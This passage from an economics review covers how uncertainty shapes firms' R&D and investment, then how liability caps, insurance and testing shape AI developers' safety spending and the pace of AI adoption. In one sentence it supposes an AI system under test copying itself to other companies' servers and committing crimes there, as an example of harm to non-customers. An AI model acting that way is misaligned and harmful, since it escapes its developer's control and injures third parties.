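*Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D* (Bloom, 2007) models how uncertainty makes firms more cautious about changing their research budgets when those changes have costs. A firm that expands its research has to hire scientists and buy equipment, and a firm that cuts back has to lay off scientists and resell equipment at a loss. In Bloom's simulations, the firm therefore changes its R&D spending only when the amount it would like to spend is far enough from what it already spends. Higher uncertainty increases the gap needed before the firm acts.

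Uncertainty then leads a firm to postpone whatever change in R&D it was planning, whether an increase or a cut. When business worsens and many firms want to cut, uncertainty keeps their R&D higher than it would otherwise be. This would explain why R&D responds late to recessions.

When uncertainty rises, the resolution effect should lead firms that are expanding their research to start projects they would otherwise have rejected, whereas Bloom's model predicts that these firms will expand more slowly. National totals can't be used to test these predictions against each other because they combine expanding and shrinking firms.

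Bloom points out that R&D changes slowly. Among American manufacturers in the 1990s, a firm's R&D rate had a correlation of 0.69 with its rate two years earlier, compared with 0.27 for capital investment and 0.08 for sales growth. This slow change fits the model, but it would also occur if research programmes took many years. The result also depends on the kind of cost a firm faces when it changes its R&D. If the cost rises with the square of the change, so that small changes are nearly free, uncertainty has almost no effect on R&D. Bloom notes there is very little evidence on the actual costs.

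### Factories, equipment and hiring

To find out how uncertainty affects investment, researchers have to measure it separately from bad news. Guiso and Parigi (1999), in *Investment and Demand Uncertainty*, used the probabilities that Italian manufacturers assigned to different levels of future demand, which let them distinguish firms that expected weak demand from firms that were unsure what to expect.

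Guiso and Parigi found that uncertainty weakens the response of investment to demand. The effect was stronger among firms that couldn't easily reverse an investment, as the delay effect predicts. It was also stronger among firms with substantial market power, as in Caballero's model, where buying a machine today makes the next one less valuable. They also ruled out the possibility that uncertain firms were just short of cash. Still, they couldn't assign uncertainty to firms at random, so uncertain firms may have differed in some unmeasured way.

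Uncertainty can make firms respond less to changes in demand without lowering their average investment. Suppose a firm that is sure of its forecasts invests 10 more than usual when demand rises and 10 less when it falls, and uncertainty halves both changes. Uncertainty then lowers investment by 5 when demand rises and raises it by 5 when demand falls. It slows the growth of capital only if firms want to expand more often than they want to shrink, which is normal in a growing economy.

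*Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics* (Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen, 2007) reports that moving a manufacturer from the lower quartile of uncertainty to the upper quartile typically halves its first-year investment response to a change in demand. *Measuring the Effects of Firm Uncertainty on Economic Activity*, which measures uncertainty from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, similarly reports that when uncertainty is high, firms' investment responds about half as much to a rise in sales and their hiring responds 30% less. The direct effect on the investment rate is much smaller, a reduction of 0.5%. Uncertainty also affects new plants and acquisitions more than decisions to get rid of capital. *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, a study of Italian companies, found that firms whose managers reported more uncertainty responded more slowly to demand.

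*The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions* reports the experiment that most cleanly separates the effects of uncertainty from those of bad news. Researchers gave randomly chosen firms information about the expected rate of economic growth, the uncertainty around it, or both. In a survey six months later, firms that had become more uncertain had reduced their prices, employment and investment compared with their earlier plans and with firms that received no information. They were also less likely to invest in new technologies or open new facilities. This uncertainty is external, since a firm cannot build something to find out how fast the economy will grow.

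Texas oil drilling is a useful test because the cost of a well is sunk and drilling it doesn't reveal what oil will sell for next year. Kellogg (2014) used the prices of options on oil futures to measure how much volatility traders expected, and used a model to calculate how much drilling should respond when that expectation changed. Actual drilling responded by about that amount. Kellogg also found that a company that ignored volatility would lose a significant amount of money.

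This is stronger evidence for the delay effect than a negative correlation alone would be, because Kellogg's model predicts the size of the response as well as its direction. Past price movements explained the companies' behaviour less well than traders' expectations did, which casts some doubt on studies that use past price movements to measure uncertainty.

### Research under uncertainty about oil and currencies

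The evidence on research spending is less consistent. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D* (Stein and Stone, 2013) compared several kinds of spending by 3,965 listed American companies between 2001 and 2011. It measured uncertainty by implied volatility, the annual volatility that traders expect in a company's share price, as inferred from the prices of options on the share with 91 days to run.

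A firm that begins a risky project may make its own share price more volatile, so a correlation between volatility and investment could arise because investment affects volatility. Stein and Stone looked for changes in uncertainty that came from outside the firm. They used daily share prices from 1996 to 2000 to estimate how sensitive each industry was to the price of oil and to 16 exchange rates. A rise in the oil price is good for refiners and bad for airlines, but a more volatile oil price makes the future less certain for both, and hardly affects most shops. They estimated the effect of uncertainty by comparing sensitive industries with insensitive ones as volatility changed. They also combined the same sensitivities with the level of prices to control for good and bad news.

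The table shows the effect of a 0.4 rise in implied volatility, about what the average company experienced in the 2008–9 financial crisis. Spending is a percentage of the existing stock (for R&D, the accumulated value of past research), and the effects are in percentage points. Unlike the "plain" estimates, the "corrected" ones adjust for reverse causation.

| | Average annual rate | Plain estimate | Corrected estimate |
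|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 21.3% | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Net hiring | 5.8% | −4.2 | −6.6 |
| Advertising | 58.7% | −5.6 | −7.6 |
| R&D | 26.7% | −0.1 | +3.8 |

When uncertainty rises, capital investment falls by 17% of its average, net hiring falls to about zero, and R&D rises by 14%. The R&D figure covers only companies that report research spending in at least one year.

The rise in R&D appears only after the correction, and it isn't obvious why. For capital investment, Stein and Stone suggest that plain estimates may be too high because new projects create uncertainty. The same bias should make the plain estimate for R&D too high, but that estimate is lower than the corrected one. Errors in measuring uncertainty could explain this, since they pull plain estimates towards zero. Some companies may also have had bad news that both raised their volatility and made them cut research.

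The 8,810 observations for R&D also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because every firm in an industry has the same estimated sensitivities and the data cover only 11 years, including one very large crisis.

Stein and Stone suggest that R&D differs from the other kinds of spending because it takes a long time to pay off and involves a lot of technical uncertainty. Money spent on advertising also can't be recovered, but advertising pays off quickly, and they find that uncertainty reduces it.

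The long delay is a better explanation than the resolution effect because the corrected estimates come from uncertainty about oil prices and exchange rates, which a firm can't resolve by doing research. But research can take years, so the firm may still have a reason to begin early, as with the slow-to-build factories in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model.

### Elections and research

American elections for governor are another source of uncertainty that firms don't control. Governors have considerable influence over taxes, regulation and permits, and election dates are fixed in advance. In *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2024) found that close elections for governor raise firms' R&D, especially in high-tech and politically sensitive industries. In a 2015 draft, Atanassov and colleagues estimated that R&D rises by an average of 4.6% in election years.

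Firms tend to cut capital investment when political uncertainty rises. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* reports that it falls by 5% before elections for governor, and by up to 15% among groups of firms especially exposed to politics. Investment also tends to be lower when the race is closer. *Policy Uncertainty and Manufacturing Investment* (2016) reports that, in a state with an average difference between the parties, doubling the winner's eventual margin of victory goes with about 2% more manufacturing investment in the election year.

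Close elections are more common in economic downturns, which also affect investment. Both studies of capital investment deal with this by using term limits, which prevent some governors from running again and so make the result harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the economy. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* finds that without this correction, the estimated effect of a close election is less than half as large. Downturns normally reduce research spending, so Atanassov and colleagues probably underestimate how much R&D rises with close elections.

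Atanassov and colleagues explain the increase by treating research done now as a growth option, which gives the firm the right to expand later if the election goes well.

This again differs from the resolution effect. A drug company runs a trial before an election for governor to have a product ready if the new governor's policies favour it. The trial doesn't help the company learn who wins, because the election happens on the same day either way.

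### Evidence that uncertainty reduces research

Several other studies find instead that uncertainty lowers R&D spending. Stein and Stone cite Minton and Schrand (1999), who found that companies with more volatile cash flows spend less on capital, R&D and advertising. In a series of papers on German manufacturers, Czarnitzki and Toole found that firms do less R&D when sales of their recent products have been volatile. Stein and Stone object that the German regressions don't control for expected returns on research, so the results may reflect lower expected returns. Firms may have good reason to expect less from their next product if sales of the last one were erratic.

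That objection doesn't apply so easily to a study of more than 4,000 companies from 1996 to 2013. The researchers also measured uncertainty from option prices, and used the volatility of oil prices and currencies, along with uncertainty about economic policy, to isolate its effect. They found that uncertainty significantly reduces R&D, investment and hiring. When they compared several time horizons, they found that R&D and capital investment respond more than hiring does to uncertainty about the distant future. Stein and Stone's measure covers only the next three months, a very short time compared with the life of a research project.

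The two studies use very similar methods but get opposite signs for research spending, so relying on Stein and Stone's 14% would be unwise. Capital investment falls in both studies, so the evidence for the delay effect is much firmer than the evidence that uncertainty raises research spending.

None of these studies tests the resolution effect directly. To do so, researchers would need cases in which technical uncertainty rose while expected returns and outside conditions stayed the same. For example, a laboratory result might make a class of drugs more likely either to work extremely well or to fail completely. If the resolution effect is strong, firms should then start more early trials.

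Ross and co-authors (2018) may come closer. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites their work as evidence that uncertainty can increase R&D when a firm's learning conditions are favourable. We would expect this under the resolution effect, but it also fits the growth-option explanation if firms that learn quickly are better at turning research into products.

### Uncertain liability

Studies of product liability are closer to the problem of safety, because they concern firms that may have to pay for harm. But researchers have to distinguish an increase in expected damages from an increase in uncertainty about them. A manufacturer certain to pay $10 million a year in damages has the same expected liability as one with a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion, but only the second faces uncertainty.

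Viscusi and Moore (1993) found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* that American manufacturers did more R&D as their expected liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, but that very high costs reduced it. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production processes, which makes sense if firms were trying to avoid lawsuits over defective designs. The study measured expected costs, and uncertainty about damages could be large or small at any given expected cost, so it doesn't show how firms respond to that uncertainty. The difference between expected cost and uncertainty is especially important when firms have liability insurance, which replaces an unpredictable payment with a regular premium.

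In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo studied companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Lawsuits over failed implants sharply increased these suppliers' liability risk in the early 1990s. The suppliers earned very little from implants compared with what a lawsuit might cost them, and some stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of new implants then fell relative to patenting of other medical devices.

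The lawsuits raised both the suppliers' expected costs and their uncertainty about those costs, so the study can't separate the two effects. It does show that firms may respond to liability by leaving a market instead of making its products safer. Neither study measures safety spending itself, since R&D and patents include both safety work and unrelated work.

### Firms exposed to AI

Gandhi and co-authors (2026) studied how companies responded to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* reports their finding that companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment afterwards. The researchers think these companies were waiting because they didn't know how much AI would change their business and expected to learn more. It is hard to rule out that some companies cut investment because they expected lower profits, or because they expected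 to employ fewer people and so need less office space and equipment.

The companies in that study are potential users of AI, and their investment is not safety spending. None of the studies described here measures how AI developers' safety spending responds to uncertainty. The R&D results are probably more relevant to safety research than the results on factories and oil wells, but they come from firms that expected to profit from their discoveries. An AI developer that makes its system safer may receive only part of the benefit.

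## When does uncertainty about harm raise a developer's safety spending?

A company about to release an AI system can respond to a possible danger in three ways. It can pay for information about the danger or a remedy (investigative spending), for example by hiring outsiders to try to misuse the system. It can pay for safeguards, such as tighter security, that make the harm less likely or less severe (protective spending). Or it can postpone the release, which costs the company revenue but doesn't appear in its accounts as safety spending.

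The uncertainty in an investigation is mostly technical. Nobody can learn how an unreleased system behaves under attack without attacking it, so the developer has the same reason to spend as the drug company in Crouzet and Eberly's example.

Protective spending is more like the town's sea wall, because the developer can't recover the cost of a safeguard if the danger turns out not to exist. If outside researchers are likely to find out soon whether the danger exists, the uncertainty is external and the developer has a reason to wait, as long as the harm can't happen before then. Some of the uncertainty is also technical, because the developer may not know how well a safeguard works until it has built one.

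When a developer considers postponing, the sunk investment is the release itself. As with the dam, waiting is worthwhile only if the developer will learn something in the meantime or use the time to build safeguards. (Some dangers may become visible only after release, which makes waiting less useful.)

### One danger and one test

The following example is illustrative. A developer is about to release a system that will do harm of either 100 or nothing. Protection costs 40 and prevents the harm completely. A test costs 5 and reveals whether the danger is real. The developer is indifferent to risk and, for now, has to pay for all the harm it causes. If p is the probability that the danger is real, its three plans have these expected costs:

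- release without protection: 100p
- protect without testing: 40
- test, and protect only if the danger is real: 5 + 40p

When p is 0.3, the plans cost 30, 40 and 17, so the developer should test. It expects to spend 17 on safety, with 5 going to the test and 12 to protection. If the harm were certain to be 30, paying for it would be cheaper than preventing it, so the developer would spend nothing on safety. The average harm is 30 in both cases, so the uncertainty raises expected safety spending from 0 to 17.

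When p is 0.5, the plans cost 50, 40 and 25, so the developer should again choose to test. If the harm were certain to be 50, it would spend 40 on protection, so uncertainty lowers expected spending from 40 to 25.

| Probability that the danger is real | Spending if the harm is certain to equal its average | Expected spending if the harm is 100 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 |
| 30% | 0 | 17 |
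| 50% | 40 | 25 |
| 80% | 40 | 37 |
| 90% | 40 | 40 |

The test is worth buying when p is between about 8% and 88%. Within that range, uncertainty raises spending if p is below 40%, because without the test the developer would do nothing, and lowers it if p is above 40%, because without the test the developer would protect fully. At 40%, the average harm equals the cost of protection.

As with the dam, uncertainty makes no difference if the developer can't learn anything before it decides.

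A developer can spend less on safety without making its system more dangerous. When p is 0.5, the test lowers the safety budget from 40 to 25 because the developer no longer pays for protection it doesn't need. The developer prevents all the harm with or without the test.

Now suppose the developer can postpone the release. Independent researchers will announce in a year whether the danger is real, and a year's delay costs 8 in lost revenue. When p is 0.3, waiting for the announcement costs 8 + 12 = 20 on average, which is less than releasing without protection but more than running the test today. If the test cost 10 instead of 5, the developer should wait for the announcement.

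If no announcement is coming and the test takes a year, the developer has to pay for both the test and the delay. The total is 5 + 8 + 12 = 25, which is still less than 30. But if a year's delay cost more than 13, the developer should release the system untested. Rivals can raise the cost of delay enough that even a cheap test is not worth the wait.

### When the test isn't worth its price

Suppose the harm will be either 50 or 450, with equal probability. The harm is now far more uncertain than before, but the test is useless because the developer should pay for protection in either case. The test would be just as useless if the harm were either 25 or 35, because then protection would never be worth buying. It is also useless if the developer can't act on the result, for example because it has promised customers a release date and can't install the protection in time.

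Real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, and p is 0.3. The developer protects after a bad result, which raises the probability of danger to 63%, but not after a good result, which lowers it to about 10%. The expected cost is now 26.2, made up of 5 for the test, 15.2 for protection and 6 for harm the test missed. The developer should still buy the test.

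The developer now expects to spend 20.2 on safety, more than the 17 it would spend with a perfect test, because over a third of the bad results are false alarms. It would pay up to 9.2 more for a perfect test, so it has some reason to fund research into better tests.

When p is 0.5, a developer with the 80% test expects to spend 25, the same as with the perfect test. But it also expects to cause harm of 10, which protecting without a test would have prevented. The test still lowers the developer's total cost from 40 to 35, although here the cut in the safety budget makes the system more dangerous.

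A less accurate test may not be worth buying. When p is 0.3, a test that is right 70% of the time would bring the expected cost to 30.8, slightly more than doing nothing, though the developer would use it if it were free. A test that is right 60% of the time would have no value, because a bad result would raise the probability of danger only to 39%, and the developer would still rather risk an average harm of 39 than pay 40 for protection.

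### Paying for only part of the harm

So far the developer has paid for all the harm it causes. Suppose instead that the law caps its liability at 35. It will never pay 40 for protection to avoid a bill of 35, even if the danger is almost certain. No test result could change that decision, so it won't buy the test either. When p is 0.3, the developer's expected cost is 10.5, 6.5 less than it would pay to test and protect. Other people bear the remaining 19.5 of expected harm.

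After an accident, a developer may lose customers or see the value of its shares fall, as well as having to pay damages. The private share of harm is the total of the developer's own losses. If an accident would cost it 25 in lost business and 35 in damages, its private share is 60, and it should buy the original, perfect test if p is at least 25%.

| Developer's private cost if the harm of 100 occurs | Lowest probability at which it buys the test |
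|---|---|
| 100 | 8% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 35 | never |

A developer with a private cost of 50 would protect if it knew the danger was real, but when p is 0.3, it won't pay 5 to find out. A developer with a small private share can therefore stop spending on investigation even though it would still act on bad news.

A cap on what the developer pays can also reverse the effect of uncertainty on spending. The developer pays the harm or 35, whichever is smaller. This payment is a concave function of the harm, so a mean-preserving spread can't raise the average payment and may lower it. Suppose protection costs 20. If the harm is certain to be 30, the cap doesn't matter and the developer protects. If the harm is 100 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise zero, the developer's expected payment without protection is 10.5. Protecting would cost 20, and testing first, then protecting only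 if necessary, would cost an average of 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11, so the developer does neither. Uncertainty has cut its safety spending from 20 to zero, although the average harm is still 30.

This wouldn't happen if the developer paid a fixed share of any harm, because its expected payment would then depend only on the average harm. A cap is worse for safety when the danger is a small chance of enormous harm, since nearly all of the harm is then above the cap.

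A shortage of assets limits how much someone can be made to pay, as a legal cap on liability does. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that for a large company this matters only when the accident is very large.

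In Shavell's model, care costs x, the probability of an accident is p(x), and the harm is H. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

x + p(x)H

A firm that is indifferent to risk, has assets y smaller than H, and must pay for any accident it causes will instead minimise

x + p(x)y

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm. Its probability starts at 10%, and each $10 million of safety work halves it. A firm that could pay for all the harm would spend about $61 million on safety and reduce the probability to 0.14%. A firm with $1 billion would spend about $28 million and accept a probability of 1.4%. A firm with less than about $144 million would spend nothing.

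This example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell shows that negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the standard removes its liability entirely, rather than just making an accident less likely. If the law in the example required $61 million of safety work, a firm would comply as long as it had at least $3.7 billion. Under strict liability, a firm with $3.7 billion would spend only about $47 million. But Shavell assumes that the legal standard is set at the best level of care. Courts would find that level hard to identify for a new kind of AI system, especially if nobody knew how much a given safeguard reduced the danger.

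Limited assets also encourage firms to do dangerous things that they shouldn't do at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Suppose an AI system would earn its developer 25 but has a 30% chance of causing 100 in harm, and a test costing 5 would show whether it is harmful. Releasing the system untested is worth 25 − 0.3 × 100 = −5 to society. Testing it and cancelling it if it is harmful is worth 0.7 × 25 − 5 = 12.5. But a developer whose liability stops at 35 expects to make 25 − 0.3 × 35 = 14.5 by releasing the system untested, so it skips the test.

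The possibility of bankruptcy could also, in theory, lead a firm to take too much care. Shavell treats care as effort, but if care costs money, a firm that goes bankrupt after an accident would have lost that money anyway, which makes care cheaper for the firm. This saving is multiplied by the probability of an accident, so, as Trout notes, it hardly matters for rare catastrophes. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms take less care when they can't pay for the harm.

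### Preferring not to know

A developer with capped liability may gain nothing from a test, but it has no reason to refuse a free one. Under some other liability rules, a developer would pay to avoid learning the result.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when the law leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are. People who are strictly liable and can pay for the harm they cause gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. In the first version of the example, for instance, the developer pays for the harm, the protection and the test, so the plan that is cheapest for it is also cheapest for everyone together.

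Under a negligence rule, the result depends on how courts treat ignorance. Suppose a court considers only whether the developer acted sensibly given what it knew. When p is 0.3, a developer that hasn't tested acts sensibly by releasing the system without protection, because protection costs more than the average harm. The developer therefore isn't negligent and pays nothing, even if the harm occurs. A developer that tests pays 5 for the test and, 30% of the time, has to pay another 40 for protection, so it spends 17 on average.

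If the court asks instead what a developer that had run the test would have done, a developer that skipped the test can't use its ignorance as a defence. It now expects to pay 30 if it doesn't test, so it tests. Shavell found that negligence rules lead people to gather the right amount of information if the rules either require them to gather it or judge them as though they already had it.

A negligence rule can also make firms test too much. Kaplow and Shavell (1992) argued that this happens because a firm that meets the standard doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Suppose protection reduces the harm from 100 to 20, and courts hold a developer negligent only if it leaves a dangerous system unprotected. Knowing whether the system is dangerous then saves the developer 18 on average, but it saves society only 12, since somebody still suffers the remaining 20. The developer would therefore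 be willing to pay 15 for a test, which is more than the test saves society.

Insurance gives cautious firms another reason to stay ignorant. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) studies people who dislike risk and don't know whether an accident would do a little damage or a lot. Information helps them choose how much care to take, but it also exposes them to classification risk, the chance of learning that they are one of the dangerous cases and will have to pay more.

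Suppose the test is free, protection costs 90, and p is 0.3. An uninsured developer faces a 30% chance of paying 100. Testing reduces that payment to 90, so the developer takes the test. Now suppose it can buy full insurance at a fair price. If it doesn't test, it pays a premium of 30 and bears no further risk. If it tests, it has a 70% chance of paying nothing and a 30% chance of paying 90. The test lowers its average cost from 30 to 27, but a developer that dislikes risk enough will refuse it. One with a wealth of 200 and a relative risk aversion of 1 would refuse.

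In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, refusing the information can also be right for society, because the people harmed are compensated whatever the firm does. That reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The model is also less relevant to a large company whose owners hold many other investments, because those owners have less reason to dislike the risk.

Finally, information can leak, or the law may force a firm to publish it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares the two kinds of disclosure, starting with firms that aren't liable for harm. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once a firm has the information. But firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. Requiring developers to publish all their safety tests could therefore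 lead them to run fewer.

Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* considers harm that nobody could have known about until some consumers had already suffered it. If sellers are strictly liable for such harm, they have a reason to test too much in secret, so that they can drop or fix a bad product before the public finds out. They also have a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. A developer may face both incentives, so the size of its testing budget alone doesn't show whether the law encourages the right amount of testing.

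### Could insurers supply the missing incentive?

A law could require the developer whose liability stops at 35 to carry insurance for the whole harm of 100. With the original test and p at 0.3, an insurer that breaks even would charge 30 to cover an untested system and nothing to cover one that was protected or had passed the test. The developer's cheapest plan would then once again be to test, at an expected cost of 17.

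The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because being uninsured costs it only 10.5. Shavell's 1986 paper explains why. If someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for liability they would never bear if uninsured. Someone indifferent to risk never buys such cover, and someone who dislikes risk buys it only if they have enough assets.

Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care only if insurers can see how careful they are. Otherwise the premium doesn't depend on care, and a fully insured firm takes none, a problem economists call moral hazard. For example, a utility with $200 million might pay for better training at its nuclear plant to protect its own money, but it may not bother once it has to buy a $1 billion policy.

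A requirement to hold enough assets would avoid this problem, but Shavell points out that it excludes some firms that should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might cause $100,000 of harm in expectation and several million dollars in the worst case. Its owner might be willing and able to pay the $100,000 but not have the millions. Shavell (2005) compared asset requirements with insurance requirements. According to Trout, the literature suggests that asset requirements may be better when a firm mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance requirements when it mainly controls the accident's size.

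Trout argues that insurance could make AI developers safer overall, an outcome he calls a net regulatory effect. This requires insurers to prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. They can do so by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, refusing to cover those who don't follow safety practices, and paying for safety research.

The argument that insurers would fund safety research applies even when developers aren't short of assets. Safety research has a large fixed cost, and much of the benefit goes to companies that didn't pay for it. Suppose a project costs 30 and would lower the expected losses of each of five developers by 10. No developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would save 50 in claims, so it would pay if it could keep enough of the saving. If it covered only two, it would save 20 and wouldn't pay. Trout cites car insurers as a precedent,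 since they jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. A few large insurers can organise this more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers can.

This is partly why Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the main AI developers, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. He doesn't expect it to appear unless the law requires developers to buy the insurance. The requirement should also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because that company would still bear the risk. He thinks the scheme would work best if the law made one party liable for the harm without proof of fault, since policyholders would then have less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

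He expects insurance to help most with accidents that harm people who aren't customers. Customers can avoid a dangerous product, so the developer already has some reason to make it safe for them. But if a system under test copied itself to other companies' servers and committed crimes there, the victims would have had no chance to avoid it. Insurance helps much less with deliberate misuse, because people can't insure against the consequences of their own intentional attacks.

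Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it didn't fund the research. His theoretical argument also relies on insurers doing things they have often failed to do. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), whom he cites as critics, give examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout also responds to the objections that nobody can price the risks of frontier AI, that insurers would become a powerful lobby, and that compulsory insurance would crowd out direct regulation.

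The pricing objection matters most for testing. In the example, an insurer that mistakenly charged 15 instead of 30 for an untested system would remove the developer's reason to test, since testing costs 17. An insurer that knew which test to ask for could protect itself by requiring it as a condition of cover. This would also stop cautious developers from buying insurance to avoid learning what a test would show.

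An insurer's assets are limited too. If it could pay only 50 of the 100, its expected loss on an untested system would be 15, and competition could push the premium down to that level even if the insurer had estimated the danger correctly. At that premium, the developer would again have no reason to test. A larger insurer, or government backing that the insurer had to pay for, would raise the amount that could be paid out, but no insurer could pay for a harm that destroyed most of the economy.

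## Can a developer learn about a danger before the harm occurs?

If a harm would be too large for anyone to pay for, the developer needs to find out about the danger before the harm occurs. The test in the worked example revealed the danger without doing any damage. Information about real AI systems comes from less convenient sources. Some arrives with time, some only when people use the system, and some from trials with a few users. Economists have modelled each of these sources, and whether they recommend faster or slower adoption depends largely on which one they assume. Most of these economists compare what a government that cared about everyone would do with what companies would do.

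### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. The number of sectors using the technology doesn't affect this rate, and so doesn't affect how fast people learn whether the technology is dangerous.

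When a disaster strikes, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become. Some can go back to the old technology, but others never can. For example, schools may be unable to get rid of language models even if the models turn out to harm learning.

Let O and N be what a sector produces this year with the old and the new technology, and gₒ and gₙ the rates at which these amounts grow. Write r for the interest rate, h for the hazard as the government currently estimates it, η for the chance that the sector would be stuck, and k for the annual damage as a multiple of N. The sector should use the new technology if

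N − O > hη × [O/(r − gₒ) + (k − 1)N/(r − gₙ)]

The left side is this year's gain. The brackets contain what a stuck sector would lose, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that k is at least 1, so any sector that can abandon the new technology after a disaster will do so.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old and new technologies start out equally good. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The interest rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by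 3.8%. Their formula also gives the timing of the earlier stages of adoption.

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Expected damage is proportional to the hazard, so when the hazard is already low, a further small fall makes the technology acceptable in sectors where it could do much more damage. (If sectors differed in how much they gained from the technology instead, learning would tend to make adoption slow down over time.)

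Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier because it soon becomes more productive than the old one. But it takes longer to spread to the dangerous sectors, because its damage also grows faster and most of its benefits are so far in the future that a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. This result depends on the damage growing with the technology's capabilities and exceeding the benefits.

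Adoption in this model is slow because the hazard starts high, and good news speeds it up. If the hazard stayed at its initial 1% a year, the first sectors would not adopt the slower-growing technology until year 37. This is not quite the delay effect, because until a disaster happens, a sector can switch back at no cost, so using the technology this year gives up no options for next year.

The example's result depends on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman say are hugely uncertain. They got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to allow for smaller disasters, but the damage in the example is far short of extinction. The inference from quiet years also assumes that the technology stays essentially the same. Twenty quiet years with one AI system would be much less reassuring about a successor with new capabilities than about the system itself.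 In Guillouet and Martimort's model of an unknown tipping point, quiet years made the decision-maker more careful, because the tipping point was then more likely to be still ahead.

Companies adopt too early in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they bear only part of the damage. In one case, a company's private cost is the square root of the damage multiple, so damage of four times output costs the company twice output. Companies would finish adopting in about year 31 with the slower-growing technology and year 40 with the faster one.

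Sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest also barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date.

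### Learning by use

Some people in the industry think developers learn very little by waiting. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) works out what follows if developers do learn very little by waiting.

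Suppose a technology produces benefits of 10 in each of two periods if the whole economy uses it. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 40 in each period. Partial use reduces both the benefits and the damage proportionally. Nobody can tell whether the technology is harmful without using it. If it is harmful, the chance of noticing this by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that used it. The interest rate is zero.

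If the chance of harm is 35%, using the technology everywhere loses 0.35 × 40 − 10 = 4 on average in the first period. The government will then know whether the technology is harmful and will continue using it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 on average. The expected net gain is 2.5, so the government should accept the initial loss. If it could learn nothing from using the technology, it should never adopt it.

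In general, let b be the benefit, d the damage and β the value today of 1 received next period. A government that can stop later should adopt fully if the chance of harm is at most

(1 + β)b/(d + βb)

and not at all otherwise. (The paper has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake, since its own payoffs give a plus.) In the example, the limit is 40%, compared with 25% when there is nothing to learn.

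The next table gives the share of the economy that should use the technology in the first period, calculated from Gans's payoffs. In the last two columns, use can never be reduced once it begins. The last column also assumes that a free laboratory study will reveal the truth before the second period.

| Chance of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, can stop | Learning by use, can't stop | Laboratory study, can't stop |
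|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0 |
| 28% | 0 | 100% | 43% | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

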